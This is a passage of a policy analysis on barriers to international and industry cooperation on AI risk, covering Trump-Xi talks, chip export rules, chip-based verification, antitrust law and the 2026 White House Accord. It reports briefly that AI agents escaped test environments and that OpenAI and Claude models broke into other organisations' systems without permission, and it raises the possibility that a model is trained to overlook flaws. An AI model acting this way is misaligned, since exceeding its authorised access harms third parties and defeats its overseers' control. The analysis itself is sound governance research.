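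*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 1 September 2026) reported that the Board had warned G20 banking leaders about the cyber risks of frontier models. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it chairs the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Banking would be a sensible place to start because American and Chinese regulators already sit on the Board together, both want to keep payments running, and banks already have a common format for reporting cyber incidents. The G20 could ask the Board to add a question to that format about whether an AI agent was involved, and to hold an exercise in which an agent attacks banks in several countries at once.

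## What stands in the way of cooperation between governments?

Governments face five main obstacles to cooperating on AI: rivalry for advantage, distrust, secrecy about their own weaknesses, the difficulty of verification, and the exclusion of countries that don't build frontier models. Rivalry and the difficulty of verification are much bigger problems for cooperation on limiting AI development, while secrecy and exclusion do more to hinder cooperation on resilience.

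| Obstacle | Effect on limits on development | Effect on resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry for advantage | Severe: a country that stops alone may lose its lead | Mild for patches and vaccines, worse for defensive AI models and the chips that run them |
| Distrust | Severe: each country must believe that the other has stopped | Moderate: a country can often test a repair or a warning for itself |
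| Secrecy about weaknesses | Moderate: a country may have to reveal how strong its models are | Severe: asking for help can show an attacker where to strike |
| Difficulty of verification | Severe: a training run leaves few signs outside the data centre | Mild: outsiders can check many defences |
| Exclusion of other countries | Mild at first: two countries have most of the computing power | Severe: an attacker can use whichever country is least protected |

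### Rivalry for advantage

The United States and China are competing to build AI that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that this competition has stalled talks on global rules. The United States also has little reason to sign an agreement that limits its AI companies, because it can regulate most of the leading ones at home.

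Two countries would both be safer if neither developed a dangerous AI capability. But a country that held back alone would give up the capability's benefits and still face the danger from the other's systems. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other to hold back first, even if it takes the risk seriously.

A software repair creates no such dilemma. When a Chinese hospital installs a patch for a flaw that an American found, the United States loses nothing, unless its intelligence services were using the flaw. The same is true of a vaccine or a better way to screen DNA orders.

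Rivalry between the United States and China affects resilience when the defence depends on the technology they are competing over. A Chinese bank could use advanced chips to run a model that looks for flaws in the bank's software, but someone else could use the same chips to train a model for the military. American export controls restrict the chips for both purposes.

### Trump and Xi's three meetings

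Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their meetings show how far rival governments will cooperate. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

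The visit produced the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh of eight. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. It already banned sales of the best American AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in other countries. Tang (2026) describes two main changes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify who is using their machines. Chip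 sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because the US government sees a higher risk that someone there will divert the chips.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it, as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports.

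These two statements are compatible if the guardrails restrict very little. A rule against letting AI start a war, for example, would place almost no burden on American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed on something of this kind. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

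The agreement builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers more kinds of military action, but Bessent didn't say what counts as "major". Neither country can easily check whether an officer on the other side made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

### What each government says it wants

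Trump opposes regulation on the grounds that it would stifle a technology he calls "almost completely good", though he concedes that it has "some bad elements" that need careful management. Bessent focuses more on China. He told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the chip rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting machines abroad, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The Treasury, Bessent's department, was therefore helping to write the restrictions while it negotiated with China about AI safety, which suggests that the administration saw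 no contradiction between the two.

But the restrictions and the diplomacy affect each other. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rented computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Tang, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed acting against the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

Xi presents China as the more cooperative of the two countries. In September, he proposed that they continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). He also wants economic growth from AI. IANS quotes him in Shenzhen calling AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He criticised trade protectionism in his speech there, and looser chip controls were among his main requests in September.

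Xi and Trump differ more in what they say than in what they have committed to. At these meetings, the two governments agreed on a way to warn each other and a restriction on one use of AI, but they announced no limit on how capable a model either country's companies may build. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Distrust and secrecy

Distrust is easiest to manage when a country can inspect what it receives. If an American team sends a repair for an open-source program, Chinese programmers can read every line before installing it. They can't do this with an American AI model that runs on American servers. If a Chinese power company asked such a model to search its software for flaws, a foreign company would receive both the software and any flaws the model found.

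A country can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with a Chinese model in July. That protects the country's data, but the country still has to trust the model. A developer could have trained it to overlook certain flaws, and nobody can yet rule this out by reading the model's parameters as a programmer reads code.

Secrecy about weaknesses can hinder cooperation on resilience more than cooperation on limiting AI development. A government that needs help protecting old hospital computers has to say which hospitals use them and how the computers are vulnerable, and attackers could use that information to choose targets. To join an agreement on training large models, the same government would have to reveal something about its AI industry, but nothing about its hospitals.

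Governments can reveal less about their own systems by sharing information about products instead of who uses them. A warning that an industrial controller has a flaw helps every owner and doesn't reveal which water companies bought it. A country could also ask for general training in dividing networks into sections without handing over a plan of its own network. These methods don't help much during an attack, when outside experts need to see the damaged system, so a country should decide in advance which experts it would let in.

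AI companies add to the secrecy because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, they have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons to hide the systems' flaws. As a result, even a government that wants to warn a rival may not have the information to do so.

### How could one country check on another's AI?

Verifying a limit on AI development is hard. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or recommending films.

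One proposal is to have the chips keep records. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system with three parts:

1. From time to time, each advanced chip saves a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory.
2. The developer keeps records of its training runs. Inspectors choose some chips, look at the snapshots, and ask the developer to show which run produced them. They can repeat small parts of that run to check the answer.
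3. Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large secret supply.

Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip. Suppose a country secretly uses 1% of its listed chips for a forbidden training run, and each of those chips would show evidence of the run. If inspectors examine 300 listed chips at random, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That chance is about the same whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or a million.

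The calculation assumes that the list of declared chips is complete. A country could pass every inspection by running the forbidden training on chips it never declared, much as Iraq hid its nuclear programme from inspectors before 1991. The method also becomes less useful as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to its confidential model parameters and training methods. American companies would probably object too. Under Shavit's proposal, the inspectors' calculations would run on machines that both parties trust, and the parameters wouldn't leave those machines. But the two countries would first have to agree on who builds and guards them.

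The November chip rule could both help and hinder verification. Data centres now have to find out who uses their chips, and an inspector would want the same information. But the restrictions give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and Bessent said there had been few orders because China was building up its own industry. He thinks that industry is many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will learn less from American sales records about how much computing power China has, and a future agreement will depend more on records from Chinese factories.

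Defences are often easier to check. Anyone can scan public web servers and estimate how many run an outdated version of PHP. Researchers can test DNA suppliers by posing as customers. In a test reported in 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. Governments could agree to let a neutral body place such orders in every member country. The suppliers would learn where their screening failed, and nobody would have to let inspectors into a secret laboratory.

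Some defences, such as stockpiles and offline backups, are hard to check from outside. But a country that lies about its backups mainly harms itself, so other countries have less need to inspect them than to inspect a frontier training run.

### Countries that don't build frontier models

The United States and China could start limiting AI development without most other countries, because they have most of the world's AI computing power. A two-country agreement on resilience would leave far more gaps, because an attacker could still order DNA from a third country or launch a cyberattack through unpatched machines there.

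Countries without frontier models have some reason to suspect that safety rules would keep them behind. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few companies over open-source models. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many countries in the Global South put access to data, computing power and infrastructure ahead of regulation.

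The two concerns overlap in the five countries that now need additional chip licences. Among them, Singapore belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and has brought Chinese and Western researchers together, while Indonesia is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If either wanted more chips for a regional centre that runs defensive models, its suppliers might have to wait for permission from the US government.

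US allies learned that they too could lose access to advanced American models when the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the administration says it doesn't require licences.

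Export controls usually require a company to get a licence before it sends certain products or technology abroad. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily meet this rule by blocking foreign addresses, because it may not know the nationality of a customer in California.

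The withdrawal lasted 19 days, a long time for an organisation in the middle of repairing its software. A British bank using one of Anthropic's two models to find flaws would have had to switch to another model or wait, even though Britain is a close American ally and the bank had done nothing wrong.

An ally that wants to prepare for another withdrawal has three choices, all with drawbacks. It can sign contracts with several American companies, but the US government could restrict them all. It can keep an open-weight model ready, but that model may be less capable, and some of the best open-weight models come from China. Or it can pay to develop its own model, which few countries can afford. For most hospitals and banks, an open-weight model is probably the best emergency option, because nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on their machines.

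Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, similarly told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His company hosts open models, so it benefits if others agree. The June withdrawal supports his point about dependence, but it doesn't settle whether releasing the most dangerous models openly would be safer.

### Where can rivals cooperate safely?

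Some research helps both sides without giving either much of an advantage. The Singapore Consensus calls such research "areas of mutual interest" in its 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition includes verification methods and risk management standards among its examples, and compares these areas to the safety information that competing aircraft manufacturers share because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline.

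In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing topics for cooperation by asking whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They judge research on verification and on shared protocols, meaning agreed ways of doing safety work, to be the most suitable.

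Governments can also use this reasoning to sort resilience projects by risk. American and Chinese researchers could compare methods for testing whether hospital staff can work without computers, and neither country would learn much it could use in an attack. Jointly testing whether a new model can design a pathogen would be much riskier, because the questions and the correct answers could both be dangerous. Each country could instead run its own test and tell the other only whether a model passed an agreed level.

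Scientists have also tried to agree on what AI should never do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series of meetings that produced the 2024 Venice statement, brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Beijing earlier that year. They proposed several red lines. For example, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. While their governments argued about chips, the scientists continued to meet, including in London in April 2026.

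Red lines appeal to diplomats because rivals can oppose the same thing without agreeing on anything else, but the lines are hard to apply. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company without being told to, and it isn't obvious whether this crossed the line on cyberattacks. Someone would have to decide whether the rule concerns what a model can do or what it has done, and how much money counts as "serious".

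At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that countries start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. The first step is sensible, but there is no good reason to leave the alert system until last. Countries can exchange warnings before they are able to verify each other's promises, and verification may take many years.

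### Does cooperation need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will produce binding rules. They expect rapid progress only when a crisis makes inaction untenable, and they want governments to prepare for that moment. They don't claim that a crisis would be welcome or would automatically lead to good rules, and they accept that countries can cooperate in some narrow areas without a crisis.

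In their account, the outcome of a crisis depends on whether people see it as a shared threat, whether someone has the recognised authority to act, whether institutions or legal procedures already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the most powerful countries and companies have reasons to keep the new rules after public attention moves on.

Governments were able to cooperate after the financial crisis of 2007–08 because the crisis created the political will and the institutions to act on it already existed. Central banks and finance ministries had the staff, data and legal powers to respond. Governments built the Financial Stability Board out of an existing forum and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses.

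The WannaCry attack of 2017 is weaker evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with strengthening national cyber agencies and helping to clarify what states shouldn't do online. It also showed the value of direct contact between technical experts. But diplomatic results came slowly. In June 2017, a month after the attack, a UN group of government experts that included the United States, China and Russia failed to agree on a report about responsible behaviour in cyberspace. A successor group agreed on one in 2021.

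Even after WannaCry, some companies didn't patch the Windows flaw it had exploited. About six weeks later, another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. If a crisis as large as WannaCry didn't get all companies to install a free patch, governments shouldn't rely on a crisis to change how the world's most valuable companies build AI.

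COVID-19 shows that even an enormous crisis can leave countries less willing to cooperate, especially if they blame each other for it. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet countries responded separately, competed for supplies and argued about where the disease came from. The Pandemic Agreement was adopted more than five years after the outbreak began, without its most important annex and without the United States.

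The argument applies better to limits on development than to resilience. DNA companies agreed to screen orders in 2009, although nobody had used synthetic DNA in a major attack. The United States issued its screening policy in November 2026 in similar circumstances. Screening costs most suppliers little and doesn't threaten any country's lead, so it takes less of a shock to get started.

The events of 2026 allow only a rough test of whether a small shock is enough to prompt action on resilience but not limits on development. The Hugging Face breach in July was a serious incident but not a global crisis. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel, and in October OpenAI began to support binding security duties. The breach may have helped, but Trump and Xi had already discussed AI guardrails in May. No comparable agreement on limiting development followed,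 which is consistent with the hypothesis.

Some of the recommended preparations are useful whether or not one accepts the crisis argument. Chatham House suggests drafting agreements now, with parts that governments can combine to suit the emergency. It cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries adopted the amendment in 2016. An AI draft might have separate parts on emergency contacts, requests for help and temporary restrictions on a dangerous model. Governments could adopt the first two without waiting for a disaster.

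### Is managing risk a national advantage?

Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, argue that a country gains an advantage over its rivals by managing AI risk well. If this is right, governments can be careful and still win, and they can start managing the risk without waiting for a crisis.

The argument is convincing for resilience at home. Whatever other countries do, a country whose hospitals can survive a cyberattack is harder to blackmail, and its companies can use AI agents for more tasks because a mistake by one agent is less likely to stop the whole business.

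But governments may not want to share tools that give them a national advantage. If the United States values its defensive models because they make it safer than China, giving them to China would reduce that advantage. Bessent's view that American companies must keep their technological lead is hard to reconcile with sharing the best tools. RAND's argument supports international cooperation mainly where one country's weakness endangers others, as with a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders or a disease that nobody detects.

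National self-interest is a weaker argument for limits on AI development than for resilience. A government can gain by preventing its own companies from losing control of a model, since the first victims may be in its own country. But if the precaution requires delaying the model by a year, a rival country may use that year to get ahead. How much the government gains from the delay then depends on how likely the accident is, and experts disagree about that.

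The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Self-interest can lead countries to patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and make emergency plans now. A binding limit on frontier AI development would require them to give up something they want, so agreeing to one may well take a crisis, a good way to verify compliance, or both.

### What middle powers can do

Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Brazil can't make the United States and China accept limits. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that anxiety about losing access to frontier AI has made these countries less willing to regulate it. But they run their own hospitals, banks and response teams, and can cooperate to protect them without permission from either power.

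Governments could start with shared emergency teams. Chatham House recommends teams of technical experts from allied countries and considers the network of AI safety institutes the best place to base them. Starting with allies is practical because countries that already share intelligence trust each other more easily. But the countries most in need of help are mostly outside those alliances, and if the teams never went there, they would leave gaps of the kind attackers look for. Members could agree from the start that any country may ask for a team's help.

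Middle powers could also set up regional pools of computing power, like those proposed in Bridgetown, and keep open-weight models ready to run on them. Such a reserve would have been useful in June, when Anthropic's models became unavailable. The members would still depend on American licences to get enough chips, so they should try to negotiate access for defensive use before they need it.

Some countries can offer rivals a neutral place to work. Singapore has done this for researchers, and another country could host the trusted machines that Shavit's verification scheme requires. Both rivals would have to accept the host, which probably rules out most members of NATO, the American-led military alliance.

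Britain has a particular opportunity to promote cooperation because it chairs the G20 in 2027, and Chatham House has urged it to use the position. The group's members include the United States, China, several large developing countries and the African Union. A proposal for global AI rules would probably fail there, given what Trump said in Shenzhen, but a narrower one might succeed. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's existing arrangements for crisis coordination to financial shocks caused by AI. The United States and China could both agree to that without slowing down their AI companies.

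## What stands in the way of cooperation among AI companies?

AI companies have much of the information that others need to protect themselves, such as how people get around a model's safeguards and what an escaped agent did. But they have commercial and legal reasons not to share it. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, but it leaves more room for cooperation on resilience than for a joint slowdown.

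### Why a company gains little from helping others

Suppose a tool for tracing escaped AI agents would cost $10 million to build. It would save each of ten AI companies $5 million, and save hospitals and other outsiders $50 million. No company would build the tool alone, because that would mean paying $10 million to save $5 million. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $1 million and come out $4 million ahead. But a company would come out $5 million ahead if the other nine paid for the tool without it.

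Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in resilience for this reason, and adds that they benefit from being vague about when they would withdraw a model. A company that states its exact criteria in advance has less room to bargain with regulators and less freedom to respond to competitors. It also has to set the threshold correctly, because people stop trusting a threshold that causes too many false alarms, and one that is too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

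Disclosing a failure can give away secrets. To explain how someone tricked a model, a company may have to describe how its safeguards work. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, it also told its competitors that it had a prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Admitting a safety problem can also attract investigators. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The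 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected that it might face high costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A deception case depends on what a company told its customers, so a company that publishes detailed safety claims gives investigators more to check than one that only says it takes safety seriously. Lawyers at other companies may therefore advise saying less, even though no public evidence shows that the FTC chose Anthropic and OpenAI because they had been open about their incidents.

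Hiding an incident is risky as well. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber's head of security paid the hackers and kept the theft from the agency, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing its investigation.

AI companies disclose some failures. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic reported that its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also reported models reaching beyond their test environments. When a model breaks into someone else's system, the victim may reveal it even if the company doesn't, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI named its models. But a near miss has no victim to reveal it, so a company can stay silent at little risk.

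To encourage American pilots to report their own mistakes, NASA has collected their reports since 1976 and removed the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI would need to be run by a body that isn't also investigating the companies, so the FTC would be a poor choice.

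### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including ways around their safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate an AI system;
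- signs that models are gaining abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

If one company discovers a trick that makes its model give dangerous laboratory instructions, it can warn the other five to test their own models. Because the members discuss only a narrow set of subjects, they avoid talking about prices and product plans, which could get them into legal trouble.

The Forum doesn't publish the warnings, so outsiders can't tell how often members send them or whether one has ever stopped an attack. The agreement also leaves out others that could use the information, such as Chinese and French AI companies and hospitals that use AI agents. The Forum could send national response teams a shorter warning that lists the kinds of system at risk but leaves out how to attack them.

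### Who kept the Seoul promise?

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their plans for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR listed 12 companies with published plans, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu had made the promise but weren't on the list. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and published the final version in August.

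The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their plans, which was harder than publishing them. In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public before publishing its safety test results. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise, but the company maintained that it was meeting its commitments.

Companies have also made their promises depend on what their competitors do. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy let it lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without them. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful companies carried on.

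That argument may be right, but it means separate promises weaken just when competition is strongest. A joint promise would solve this, because no company would have to hold back alone, but it is also the kind of agreement that competition law is most likely to forbid.

### What competition law forbids and allows

The main American law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In a case about AI safety, a court would have to answer these questions:

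1. **Did the companies agree on anything?** A company may slow down by itself. Competitors who make similar decisions haven't necessarily reached an agreement, even if each knows what the others are doing.
2. **What did they agree on?** Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are generally illegal whatever the reason for them.
3. **If it was another kind of agreement, did it do more harm than good?** The court weighs the damage to competition against benefits such as better or more reliable products.
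4. **Did it harm the people who are suing?** If so, they can recover three times their losses.

US antitrust law doesn't generally excuse agreements between competitors on safety grounds. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court replied that Congress, not the courts, should consider claims that competition itself is dangerous. Courts might respond the same way to AI companies that agreed to release models more slowly.

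Companies can also use safety cooperation to avoid making a product safer. In 1969, the US government accused the large carmakers of using a joint research programme on air pollution to delay fitting equipment that would reduce emissions. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to sharing technical information. In 2014, the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Much of the information that AI companies would share for resilience is similar. The table shows the rough legal risk of different kinds of cooperation, although a court would look at the details.

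| Cooperation | Likely legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning competitors of an escaped agent or a way around safeguards | Low | It is technical and says nothing about prices or plans |
| Developing common tests or an incident form | Low | Each company can still decide what to release |
| Agreeing on minimum safeguards before any release | Medium | It may improve products, but could also keep out smaller companies |
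| Agreeing to delay models or limit their capability | High | It resembles an agreement to limit output |

Most cooperation on resilience falls in the first two rows, so competition law is a weak excuse for a company not to warn others about an attack.

### The slowdown statements of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day.

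Amodei explained his plan in a television interview the next day, according to the Chinese journalist 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Evaluators from outside non-profits, or perhaps one day from government, would watch how a company trains and runs its models. Other companies would then accept evaluators. Finally, the companies would agree on safety standards for releasing models, and perhaps on how quickly to release them, with the government present.

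Cooperation among AI companies can create legal problems. In an essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work.

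Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they could be talking about different kinds of work. OpenAI can invite outside evaluators or publish more test results without asking its competitors. It can also slow down on its own. A few weeks later, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. An exemption matters only when companies want to agree on something a court might forbid, such as the pace of releases.

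### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

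*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of using "collective restraint" in place of each company's own responsibility. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their lawyer believes that AI could escape human control, and thinks this is more likely if profit-making companies write the safety rules in private.

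The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. They have public statements from one day in September and a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, that acknowledged the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. But the July statement asked governments to support a global slowdown, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act. The September statements are better evidence for the plaintiffs, because one company proposed a slowdown and its competitors said yes. Even so, a company can say that everyone should slow down without committing to do so itself.

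The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, which would be hard if the companies kept improving their models as fast as before.

A lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. The companies must pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages. Their employees may also become afraid to talk about safety with people at other companies, even in harmless conversations about software flaws.

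### Would an exemption help?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is leading the AI race and preparing to go public. A uniform slowdown could help the leading companies keep their lead, whatever their motives.

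Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would help because the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Regulators could clarify, for example, that companies may warn a competitor about an escaped agent but may not discuss release dates. Guidance is also easier to correct than an exemption that proves too broad.

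However, guidance binds only the regulators. The subscribers could have sued even if the FTC had approved the conversation in writing. Two existing laws offer more protection:

- Companies that do joint research can register it with the government under a law from 1984. If someone sues them successfully over the research, they usually pay only the actual losses instead of three times as much. This would suit companies that want to develop shared safety tests.
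- The Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. The government used it in 2020 so that competing companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

The second law is close to what Amodei asked for, with officials present and a limited list of subjects. It would still require an administration that wants the companies to cooperate. Clear guidance is probably enough for most resilience work, but Congress should decide whether companies may agree on the pace of development.

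### The White House Accord

President Trump chose to let the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they hack into systems unexpectedly. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

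The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed on:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; hire an outside auditor; make public a schedule for introducing technical controls |
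| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal rules for the controls; aim to have the board committee meet and check compliance |

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. A company only has to "aim" to meet the board committee deadline. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may never see what they find.

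The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The president's approval doesn't by itself make those meetings legal. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by saying that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The six companies face little legal risk if they discuss test methods, but the accord may not protect them if they discuss how quickly to release models.

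Amodei has since turned to legislation. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for an AI law and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken to follow them.

### Do national deals help international ones?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would share information about risks. These promises gave other countries something to build on, as the US government wanted. Three months later, the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct, which covers much of the same ground. The Seoul promises followed in 2024 and included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

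The 2026 accord comes from a government that opposes global rules, so other countries will have to use it on their own initiative. But it includes companies that those countries have found hard to reach. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call in November, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. If Google's auditor finds a weakness that affects users everywhere, a foreign government would benefit from knowing about it.

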